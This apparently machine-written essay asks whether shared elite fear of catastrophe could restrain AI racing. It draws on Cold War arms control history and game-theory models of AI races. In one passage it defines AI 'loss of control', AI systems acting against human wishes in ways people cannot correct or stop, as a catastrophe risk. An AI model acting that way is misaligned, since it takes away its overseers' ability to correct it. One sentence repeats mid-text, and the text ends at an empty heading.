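# Shared elite fear of catastrophe as a driver of AI restraint

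## How could shared fear lead rivals to hold back?

Shared fear of catastrophe is one partial explanation of why the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on their nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The fear is that of elites, the small group of heads of government, senior officials, company heads and leading scientists whose decisions or expert standing shape a technology. On this account, elites on both sides came to believe that a nuclear war could end in a disaster that neither would escape, and each side came to know that the other believed it too. This common belief made both more willing to show restraint, which here means giving up or slowing something an actor could do and would otherwise gain from doing.

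Some of the people who built modern AI now reason the same way about it. MIT Sloan reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks helped make today's systems possible, told an audience that "we're all in the same boat with respect to the existential threat" and so ought to be able to cooperate against it. Russia Matters' *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI* reports that he cited nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent. In 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement that set extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*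 (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, said they agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Such a slowdown is usually called pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

The argument is that fear helped to limit nuclear weapons, that the AI elite now voices a similar fear, and that AI can therefore be limited too. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a class of weapon, that it is hard to detect, that private firms do much of the work, and that experts disagree about the danger. Hatz replies that a precedent can also teach through its differences. That seems right,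 but it means that somebody has to check each step of the argument for differences between the two cases.

### The weapons, the treaties and the AI terms

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to fuse isotopes of hydrogen, and its power has no obvious upper limit. The first full American test, in 1952, released roughly seven hundred times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955, the same year Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others issued the Russell-Einstein Manifesto against nuclear war.

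The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, signed less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against incoming missiles to two sites each. A country that gives up a nationwide missile defence stays open to retaliation, so it is less tempted to strike first and its rival is less worried that it will.

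Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. Much of the literature discusses it in connection with superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant domain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats loss of control as a public cost because it would fall on both the developer and the rival. The nuclear comparison is tempting because of this shared harm.

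The prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems with little or no human work, can frighten a government into either stopping or hurrying. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that very rapid improvement would leave little time to work out new methods of control, and that methods which work on one generation of systems might fail on the next. But rapid improvement could also turn a small lead into a decisive military advantage, which gives a government a reason to hurry.

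### Five steps from fear to a limit

Rivals have a "shared fear" when they all believe that a technology could cause a catastrophe none of them would escape, and each knows that the others believe it. This is a stronger condition than many people being afraid. It takes several steps for shared fear to produce a working limit, and each step can be tested separately.

1. Elites believe in the danger. Public statements are weak evidence, since alarm can be useful to people who do not feel it. A costly signal is better: an act that shows a belief is sincere because someone without the belief would not pay its price.
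2. Rivals know that they share the belief. A government that dreads a technology, but supposes that its rival does not, has no reason to expect the rival to hold back.
3. They come to prefer joint restraint. Each would rather see both sides stop than take the lead itself.
4. They agree a binding limit, a rule in law or treaty that forbids or caps an activity and attaches consequences to breach. A voluntary commitment, which is a public promise that its maker can change or drop without legal penalty, does not get this far.
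5. They keep it. This normally requires verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

Rivals who share a fear of catastrophe may still not hold back if cheating is slow to detect. In the model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the first state to break an AI agreement has close to an even chance of winning the resulting race if others catch it quickly, and a much better chance if it can build up a lead unseen. Slow detection therefore makes cheating more attractive, and a state that expects others to cheat will be reluctant to sign.

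A treaty does not prove that the earlier steps happened. Governments also sign arms agreements to save money, to quiet public anger or to stop other countries from getting the weapons, and even a frightened leader may sign for one of those reasons. Evidence for the first step also does not show that the later ones happened. Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium on superintelligence may be closer than people assume, and they cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the founding of AI safety institutes. Most of this is evidence about whether people believe in the danger. A joint declaration is also some evidence of what rivals know about each other's views, but it reveals little about what either would give up.

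### How an expert's fear becomes a government's

Heads of government seldom work out for themselves what a new technology might do. They turn to what the political scientist Peter Haas called an epistemic community, a network of experts, often from several countries, who share an understanding of a problem and carry it into government. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, set four conditions for such a community. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, share beliefs about cause and effect, agree on how to judge whether a claim is sound, and pursue a common policy.

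His mechanism starts with uncertainty. When success depends on what other states choose and a policy's consequences are hard to estimate, officials need help interpreting the problem, so they listen to experts who can provide it. These experts may tell a government outright where its interests lie, or describe the problem in a way that leads officials to draw the conclusion themselves. If the experts then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view outlasts the original scare. If their colleagues in a rival country share that view, the two governments can arrive at compatible policies without either forcing the other.

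Nuclear arms control was one of the original cases in research on epistemic communities. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argued that an American epistemic community played a key role in creating the international understanding on which arms control rested. That community consisted of several factions that shared some ground against their rivals, so members of an epistemic community need not agree on everything. They also need not all be scientists. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most later research had narrowed the concept to groups of scientists, when it covers professional networks with policy expertise generally.

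Fear alone does not meet Haas's conditions, however. Suppose two AI researchers both think that superintelligence could kill everyone. One concludes that nobody should build it, and the other that a careful company must build it before a careless one does. They share a fear but have no common policy, so a minister who consulted both would get no clear advice. Haas also argued that even when experts agree, how far states follow them depends strongly on the international distribution of power. One study in his volume, on the planning of the postwar economic order, found that experts could agree only in areas away from political conflict.

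### The rival as a source of fear

The other half of the problem is the security dilemma, which is older than nuclear weapons. In the standard account, by the international relations scholar Robert Jervis, many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. His *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) uses the British navy as an example. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to protect its shipping, but such a fleet threatened any other country with a coast, colonies or trade, largely regardless of Britain's intentions.

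Jervis explained the resulting choices with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. Several hunters can catch a stag if all keep their posts, but any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit, a smaller meal, and then the others get nothing. Every hunter's first choice is to catch the stag together. But a hunter may leave because he suspects that another has misunderstood the plan or cannot resist a rabbit, and if he voices this suspicion, the others become more likely to leave too. States have a further worry, because a government that means to cooperate today cannot bind its successors.

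Game theorists call this an assurance game (also a "stag hunt" or "trust dilemma"), in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The difference matters a great deal for the argument from fear, because rivals in an assurance game need to convince each other that they will hold back. In a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, a side convinced that its rival will hold back would still race, because it could then win.

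### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration and do not estimate anything. Two rivals each choose to race towards a powerful technology or to hold back. Racing alone gains 4 and costs the side left behind 8. If both race, neither gets ahead and these effects cancel. Each racer also adds a probability *p* of a catastrophe that costs both sides 100, so one racer brings an expected loss of 100*p* to everyone and two racers bring 200*p*. (Adding the probabilities is a slight simplification.) One side's expected payoffs are then:

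| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −8 − 100*p* |
| Race | 4 − 100*p* | −200*p* |

If the rival holds back (the left-hand column), racing is the better choice when 4 − 100*p* is more than zero, that is, when *p* is below 4%. If the rival races (the right-hand column), racing is the better choice when −200*p* is more than −8 − 100*p*, that is, when *p* is below 8%. These two thresholds divide the possible values of *p* into three ranges.

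Below 4%, racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. At 2%, for instance, both sides race and each expects −4, though each could have had 0 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both sides race even though they are afraid and correctly believe that together they are creating a 4% chance of disaster.

Between 4% and 8% the case is an assurance game. At 6%, if its rival holds back, a side gets 0 by holding back too and −2 by racing. If the rival races, the side gets −14 by holding back and −12 by racing. Its best choice therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do. At 6% it should hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 50% likely to do so, and at 7% the threshold drops to 25%. The most hopeful effect of greater fear in the model is that rivals can cooperate with less trust. Katzke and Futerman make the same point about a treaty on superintelligence,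 and infer that verification could be good enough even if it were far from perfect.

Above 8%, holding back is always best. At 10%, a side whose rival races expects a payoff of −18 if it holds back and −20 if it races too, so it holds back even without a treaty.

Now suppose one side believes that *p* is 6%, the other believes it is 2%, and each knows the other's view. The confident side races, because 2% is low enough that racing is best whatever the other side does. The worried side expects this. Holding back would give it −14 and racing −12, so it races too, even though it believes this contributes to a 12% risk that it would have preferred to avoid. Both sides also race if both believe 6% but each mistakenly thinks the other believes 2%. Their fear doesn't restrain them in that case, because neither knows that the other shares it.

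If beliefs are equal again but the loss from being left behind rises from 8 to 12, as if each side had come to think worse of the other, racing is the best answer to racing for any *p* below 12%, up from 8%. At 10%, staying out gives −22 and joining in gives −20, so a danger that would previously have stopped each side, whatever the other did, no longer does. At 6%, the confidence each side needs that the other will hold back rises from 50% to 75%. The 4% threshold does not change. Greater fear of the rival therefore makes joint restraint much harder to reach, though still possible.

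Katzke and Futerman give a starker example with a similar lesson. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it, but that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, with results just as bad for the United States. A government that cares about its own survival would build it despite fearing a loss of control, because it fears its rival more.

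The size of the prize also matters. If racing alone gained 7 instead of 4, racing would always be best for *p* up to 7%, and only a narrow range of *p* would produce an assurance game. If the prize were larger than the penalty for losing (for example, 8 and 4, with *p* at 6%), each side would want to race if its rival held back and hold back if its rival raced. This is the game of Chicken, which shared fear of the same disaster can also produce. Jervis observed that in Chicken each side tries to persuade the other that it will not give way, so the side that seems less afraid can exploit the side that seems more afraid.

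### Where the published models disagree

Researchers have built more careful versions of this example for AI, and they do not all reach the same answer. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can substitute for human thinking on most tasks) at either a normal or an accelerated pace. Each country compares the shared cost of accelerating with what it can expect to gain by accelerating alone. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that winning is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country at the normal pace would still beat an accelerating one a quarter of the time. The shared cost must then exceed 2 before the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma and becomes a coordination game.

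After that, Abraham and colleagues say, cooperation still needs common knowledge of the risk and some way to verify promises. They cite nuclear arms control as a historical parallel, so their model is close to a formal version of the argument from fear. But they assume that both countries perceive the risk identically, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Roussel and colleagues also leave differing beliefs to future work. This is a large omission because governments in a race may see the danger very differently.

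In the Roussel model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. With evenly matched rivals, a winner-takes-all prize and little technological uncertainty, the model's formulas put the lower threshold at a catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good, and the upper threshold at about 8.9 times. If the winner's advantage is reduced by 30%, the thresholds fall to roughly 0.8 and 5.9. When one country is ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader, confident and frightened, pauses while the laggard takes the opportunity to race.

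*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, states the lower threshold simply. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10% chance of losing control is enough to make a mutual pause stable. If it would be 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is enough. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, and neither did the 4% figure above. The author accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

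The sharpest disagreement is about whether one side's restraint makes anybody safer. In the worked example it does, because each racer adds its own share of danger. Abraham and colleagues instead assume that a single accelerating country brings the full shared harm. Once a rival accelerates, holding back prevents none of that harm, so in their model accelerating is the best reply no matter how much a country fears it.

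*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further. In a nuclear standoff with credible retaliation, waiting keeps the peace, so the worse a war would be, the greater the gain needed to make a first strike worthwhile. For example, with a one-in-ten chance of disarming the enemy and a disaster that means a loss of 100, the prize would have to exceed 900. Doubling the loss would double the required prize. In the paper's AI race, waiting does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, and the point at which a player deploys its system stays the same no matter how bad the disaster would be. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues informally that a country can build nuclear weapons and never use them, but that on the pessimists' own view, building such an AI already amounts to using it.

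Which assumption fits AI is partly a factual question. If the danger is an accident that any hurried laboratory might have, it falls when fewer laboratories race. But if the danger comes only once, from the first system to pass some threshold, a laboratory that drops out may change only who builds that system. Both could be true to some degree, and I know of no model that shows how much each contributes.

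 Both could be true to some degree, and none of these models settles the proportions.

Believing that advanced AI will be very powerful tends to raise both leaders' fear of catastrophe and the value they see in winning the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that governments convinced enough about advanced AI to take its safety seriously would be equally convinced that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. Katzke and Futerman start from the same premise but conclude that a technology powerful enough to be worth racing for is too dangerous to race for. Rivals could race or hold back, depending on whether decision-makers' fear of catastrophe grows faster than the value they place on winning.

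Americans split in this way over the hydrogen bomb. Jervis recounts that opponents of a crash programme to build it thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. The programme's advocates answered that if the Russians built it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Both camps warned of disaster, but the advocates feared a Soviet bomb without an American one, which gave them a reason to build. Whether shared fear leads to restraint therefore depends on what an elite fears as well as how much, and on whether the people who share the fear can stop the work.

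## Did scientists' warnings restrain nuclear weapons?

Fear of catastrophe helped start the American nuclear programme before it did anything to limit it. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, prepared with the physicist Leo Szilard, which told President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. Many of the scientists who later joined the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, did so because they thought Germany might build one first. By 1944 it was clear that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb, but almost everyone on the project carried on working. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left, and *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Spaulding, 2025) describes him as the only physicist to have withdrawn on moral grounds.

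### The alarm that failed

On 1 June 1945 a committee advising the American government concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Seven scientists at the bomb project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, under the physicist James Franck, disagreed. Their *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), usually called the Franck Report, argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, because scientists abroad already knew the underlying facts. It said an arms race was certain once the United States revealed the weapon, unless there was effective international control. The scientists proposed demonstrating the bomb over an uninhabited area, in front of representatives of the future United Nations, according to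 La radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan*. The report reached Washington on 12 June, and eight weeks later the United States bombed Hiroshima.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had also failed the year before, when he urged Winston Churchill to share nuclear science openly to prevent an arms race. *Taking a Stand* (Nickerson, 2013) quotes Rotblat's recollection that Churchill could hardly follow Bohr's speech, gathered only that Bohr wanted to give the secret to the Russians, and thought of interning him.

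After the war, the scientists campaigned publicly for international control of atomic energy. They founded the Federation of American Scientists, a British counterpart and a journal, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Their lobbying helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under a civilian commission in 1946. Hopes for international control rested on the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations for the American government in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, beginning with uranium mining, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was running.

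Five days later the Soviet Union proposed reversing the order by banning the weapons and destroying existing ones before arranging the controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

Historians still argue about whether either government wanted its own proposal to succeed. Even if both did, the order of the steps mattered greatly because only one side had the bomb. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its programme and opened its territory while the United States stayed armed for an unstated period. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed with only a promise as assurance. Both governments said they dreaded atomic war, and they probably did, but each had more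 reason to dread being the side that disarmed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, well within the ten years that the Franck Report had allowed for other countries to catch up.

### How Russell found his signatories

A second wave of alarm began in March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, exploded with far more force than its designers expected. Radioactive fallout covered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone, and one of them died. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how the hydrogen bomb had developed quickly and in secret until the accident, which made fallout a worldwide concern. Scientists added to that concern by disputing official claims that fallout posed little danger to health.

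The following month the BBC invited Rotblat and the philosopher Bertrand Russell to discuss the test. Two days before Christmas, about seven million people heard Russell's radio talk "Man's Peril". The German physicist Max Born wrote to him suggesting a joint statement by Nobel laureates, and Russell took the idea to Einstein.

Russell wanted people with opposing politics to sign his warning about nuclear weapons. He told the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Communist, that he was an anti-Communist and was anxious to work with him for exactly that reason. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* recounts that he drafted the text to be acceptable on both sides of the Iron Curtain. Einstein agreed to sign on 11 April 1955, a week before he died.

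Eleven people signed the manifesto, nine of them Nobel laureates, but the Communist bloc was barely represented. Scientists in the Soviet Union and China refused to sign, according to the History News Network. Joliot-Curie and the British physicist Cecil Powell were Communists, but they lived in the West. McMaster University's *Einstein's Approval of the Manifesto* points out that Leopold Infeld of Poland's name was crucial because he was the only signatory from behind the Iron Curtain. The manifesto could therefore show American leaders at most that some Western Communists and one Pole shared the fear, not that the Soviet elite did.

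Nickerson went through the replies in Russell's papers and found that hardly any of those who refused to sign disputed the danger. Bohr thought the dangers were already common knowledge and asked what new information a declaration could contain. Edgar Adrian, the Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, wrote that nobody needed scientists to point out what a major war with hydrogen bombs would do. He and the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha also wanted to stay impartial while they worked on the effects of testing. Otto Hahn, who had helped to discover nuclear fission, did not want his name beside those of Communists.

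The Swedish physicist Manne Siegbahn made what seems to me the best objection.

He wrote that Eisenhower, Stalin and Stalin's successors had all declared that they hated war, and that a government could profess such fear without giving anything up. He therefore expected another resolution asking governments to seek peace to change little, and thought Moscow might use it as propaganda.

The manifesto makes the argument from shared fear in almost pure form: "All, equally, are in peril", and if people understand the peril, there is hope that they may avert it together. Its closing resolution, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, urged governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully. The text also favoured an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons as part of a general reduction of armaments, though Russell doubted that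 such a promise would survive the outbreak of a war. It did not propose an inspectorate, a timetable or a first step. The National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* notes how quickly the manifesto moves from human extinction to a moderate appeal to governments. Russell intended some of this vagueness, and told the American geneticist Hermann Muller that scientists had no special competence in how to avoid war. By Haas's conditions, the signatories shared values and a belief about the danger, but hardly a common policy.

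Newspapers around the world printed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, but the governments it addressed kept building nuclear weapons. American and Soviet leaders met in Geneva nine days after its launch, at a summit already planned, and did not agree to any limits on arms. The Soviet Union tested its two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, and Britain tested its own hydrogen weapons in 1957. Kraft and colleagues point out that secret government studies had already made leaders fully aware of what a thermonuclear war would do. The manifesto's separate effect is therefore very hard to identify, because the same bomb had alarmed scientists and officials at about the same time.

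### What Pugwash added

The most useful part of the manifesto was probably its call for a conference, which Joliot-Curie had insisted on and Russell had at first resisted. The conference took two years to arrange, and the organisers sent 64 invitations. In July 1957, twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including seven Americans and three Soviets, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton had offered to pay for a meeting there.

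The Pugwash meetings were private. Participants came as individuals, could speak without being quoted in the press, and issued a joint statement at the end. But the Soviet government chose the Soviet participants and monitored what they said, and at the first session the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch caught the Soviet interpreter adding propaganda to a colleague's remarks. Unlike a manifesto, Pugwash was a continuing effort. A standing committee with American, British and Soviet members met two or three times a year, and Rotblat ran the organisation until 1973. By 1962 the annual conference had 175 participants. In 1967 Rotblat described Pugwash as an unofficial channel for airing ideas before governments took them up.

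In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023), a summary of his research, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that Soviet scientists had privileged access to their government because its leaders respected them, while American scientists had to compete with other groups for a hearing. But the American participants were also well connected. Paul Doty, a chemist who attended the first conference, belonged to an arms control seminar at Harvard and MIT around 1960. Its other members included McGeorge Bundy and Jerome Wiesner, who soon became President Kennedy's advisers on national security and science, and Henry Kissinger, who later oversaw the talks that produced the ABM Treaty.

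### The claim about the test ban

The first treaty for which Pugwash has claimed some credit is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Scientists plausibly influenced it in part through their work on fallout. They made fallout a public issue, the first Pugwash conference set up a working group on radiation hazards, and later meetings pooled what was known. The treaty then banned the kinds of test that spread most fallout. But much of this influence would have come through public anger rather than a fear shared by elites.

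The other route is a technical proposal. British Pugwash (2025) recounts that American and Soviet scientists at a 1962 meeting developed the "black box", a sealed set of instruments that could monitor earth tremors remotely to help detect underground explosions. It credits that meeting and the discussions that followed with influencing the treaty. The idea reached the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who told Kennedy in December 1962 that he would accept a few automatic seismic stations. But the treaty left underground testing legal, so the governments avoided the detection problem that the black boxes were meant to solve.

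Perhaps the proposal kept the talks going, or helped persuade each side that the other was serious. *Unarmed Forces*, a Physics Today review of Evangelista's main book on the subject, praises his detailed account of Khrushchev's changing approach to a ban. The EA Forum's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* cites a literature review by the historian Paul Rubinson for the Urban Institute, which found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash played a key role in enabling both the test ban treaty and the ABM Treaty. For the test ban, "key" looks too strong if it means the treaty would have failed without Pugwash.

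### How Soviet scientists changed their minds about missile defence

The ABM Treaty is the better case because one can trace how an idea spread. American scientists came to think that missile defences, which seem harmless, could be dangerous for two reasons. First, a country facing a new defence can restore its threat by building more missiles, which is usually cheaper, so defences feed an arms race. Second, defences can reward whoever attacks first, and both sides would know this in a crisis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side has 1,000 warheads and enough interceptors to stop 200. If a country waits to be attacked, 800 warheads get through. If it strikes first and destroys 800 of its rival's warheads, the rival has only 200 left to fire back, and the interceptors might stop them all.

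Adler's account of the treaty begins with this American argument, which the US government adopted as its basis for negotiation and which then spread to the Soviet Union. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* concentrates on the Soviet side and argues that the scientists who crossed between the blocs mattered because they could carry an argument into a closed government.

In January 1964, at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, the Soviet physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov argued that his country should have missile defences. According to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989), American scientists replied in talks that year that a determined adversary could defeat such defences, and proposed a treaty to limit them. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, finds that the head of the Soviet delegation had become more sympathetic by the end of the year, after further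 informal meetings. These meetings depended on Pugwash, because the two countries' scientists had almost no contact of this kind before it began in 1957.

The Soviet government took longer to accept the American case against missile defence. Premier Alexei Kosygin still rejected it at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. That year a leading Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about it in front of foreigners at a Pugwash conference, and the dispute caught the leadership's attention. In December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of a Soviet-American study group that had grown out of Pugwash. Formal talks opened in 1969, and the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972.

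Rani rates the evidence that Pugwash changed participants' minds as strong, but the evidence that their views then changed government policy as weak. The scientists had connections to leaders, and Soviet negotiators came to use the American reasoning. But there is very little direct evidence of a scientist putting the case to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and negotiators may have borrowed American language only to show that they were ready to deal. Soviet leaders could also have heard the argument from American officials.

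Rani thinks two explanations are about equally likely. In one, the Soviet leadership still hoped that missile defence might work, and the scientists' warnings persuaded it to accept the treaty. In the other, its technical advisers had already concluded that the technology would not work. Accepting the treaty would then hardly count as restraint, because it gave Brezhnev a diplomatic success while the Soviet Union gave up almost nothing of military value.

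Even on the first explanation, Pugwash worked by changing beliefs about missile defence rather than by making anyone more afraid, since both governments already feared nuclear war. The Americans passed on the belief that a missile shield could make such a war more likely, together with a remedy that both governments could sign. Fear alone could as easily have led to support for more missile defence, as it did in Millionshchikov's first speech.

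### Archives and recollections

Pugwash's influence on governments is less well documented than the making of the manifesto, for which Russell kept the letters. Kraft and colleagues note that many of the relevant documents remain classified, and Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, lists the privacy of the meetings among the obstacles to research. This leaves a lot of room for participants' own accounts, which tend to be generous about their influence. Rotblat, for example, thought the manifesto had contributed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to RUSI's *Introducing the Russell-Einstein Manifesto in the Modern World*. The accounts also sometimes disagree. Von Hippel dates the decisive talks on missile defence to 1964, while a letter from Soviet scientists, described in Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms-Control Advisers*, dates the persuasion to the late 1960s.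 Both could be right if different people were persuaded at different times.

One of Evangelista's best finds is a draft memorandum of September 1972 from Millionshchikov's papers in the archive of the Russian Academy of Sciences. It credits Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ABM Treaty. The document is valuable because Millionshchikov was not writing for a Western audience. However, he was the head of a delegation reporting to his superiors on how useful the delegation had been. The memorandum proves that he made the claim to them in 1972, but it is weaker evidence that the claim was true.

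### The case for state interest

Evangelista lists other causes of Soviet-American cooperation besides the scientists: rough parity between the two arsenals, the cost of the arms race, and memories of the Second World War, which made the Soviet fear of nuclear war genuine. Parity could explain a good deal of the timing. A freeze in 1946 would have locked in an American monopoly, but by 1972 it would lock in near equality. Cost would also have been a reason to limit arms even if nobody had ever met at Pugwash. A sceptic can therefore accept that the meetings changed minds and still argue that the treaties would have come at about the same time without them. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book devoted to Pugwash, call its impact on world politics modest.

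Western critics complained that Pugwash served Moscow, and Evangelista recalls that at worst they described it as a Communist front. They had some grounds, because the Soviet government hoped to use the conferences for propaganda and one Soviet participant was a KGB agent. But the surveillance that made Washington suspicious of Pugwash may also have been one way American arguments reached the Kremlin, since agents watching the Soviet delegates could report what foreigners told them.

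Scientists also designed the weapons, and some of them opposed the treaties. Edward Teller, a physicist who had been central to the American hydrogen bomb, argued in the 1950s that fallout was a minor danger and that further tests would produce cleaner weapons. In 1963 he urged the Senate to reject the test ban. Like other advocates of the hydrogen bomb, he feared a Soviet lead above all.

### Eight years

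The test ban came eight years and one month after the manifesto and eighteen years after the Franck Report. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 came sooner and banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica, but nobody had deployed nuclear weapons there. The ABM Treaty came nearly seventeen years after the manifesto and more than eight years after the argument at Udaipur.

Between 1955 and 1963 the American stockpile grew from about 2,400 warheads to about 28,000, and the test ban did not remove any of them. The 1972 ABM Treaty limited defences, but Rani doubts that it slowed the growth of offensive forces much, because the Soviet stockpile kept rising quickly afterwards. The treaty ended after the United States withdrew in 2002.

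The dates also make it difficult to credit the manifesto with the first of these treaties. For seven years after 1955, scientists issued warnings and governments negotiated on and off without agreeing on a test ban. Governments signed a treaty within ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

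## Did the fear felt in the Cuban Missile Crisis produce restraint?

The Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba in the summer and autumn of 1962, and in mid-October an American spy plane photographed the launch sites. On 22 October President Kennedy revealed the missiles on television and announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, while his armed forces prepared to invade the island. On 27 October a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American plane and killed its pilot. Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

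The danger was greater than Kennedy knew. According to Kristensen and Norris's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, the Soviet Union had 158 nuclear warheads in Cuba by the time of the blockade, nearly 100 of them for short-range weapons. Soviet troops would most likely have used some of these if the United States had invaded, as its military was recommending.

### What the two leaders feared

Kennedy's main fear was miscalculation. In his *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 22, 1962*, he wrote that he had worried most that the Soviet government would misread American determination, since he did not think any sane leader would deliberately start a nuclear war. His speechwriter Theodore Sorensen later recalled that Kennedy had put the odds of war between one in three and even. In a meeting with his advisers on 27 October, which he secretly taped, Kennedy argued that an invasion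 would be hard to justify if a trade for the missiles in Turkey could have removed the ones in Cuba.

The memoirs should be read with more caution. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, closed *Thirteen Days* (1969) with a chapter on "placing ourselves in the other country's shoes". But Sorensen, who edited the book after Robert Kennedy's death, admitted in 1989 that he had cut its account of the deal over Turkey. The published version therefore showed more firmness and less compromise than there had been.

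Khrushchev was frightened too, and he admitted it in private. *Fear and Learning in Tehran* (Cohen, 2015) quotes him telling the Presidium, the top Soviet decision-making body, that "we started out and then got afraid". He worried that the Americans would attack, Soviet forces would resist, and a big war would follow. In December he said that of course he had been scared, and that it would have been insane not to be.

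Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, which reached Kennedy in a *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), comes very close to defining shared fear. Khrushchev wrote that if war broke out, neither government would have the power to stop it. Each country would receive whatever it hurled at the other, "and I think that you also understand this". He compared the crisis to a knotted rope that the two of them were pulling so tight that soon nobody would be able to untie it. He also mentioned thanking Bertrand Russell for showing alarm about the fate of the world. This is a faint trace of Russell's manifesto, but thanking Russell also suited Khrushchev, because Russell's telegrams had been much harsher to Kennedy than to him.

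Khrushchev's letter to Kennedy was also a bargaining move. He insisted that the missiles were purely defensive and asked for a promise not to invade Cuba, and a leader who wants a concession has good reason to stress the danger of refusing it. His remarks to the Presidium are better evidence because he had less to gain from them. The withdrawal is also better evidence because it hurt his standing, since he retreated in public while the American promise to remove missiles from Turkey stayed secret.

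### From the hotline to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

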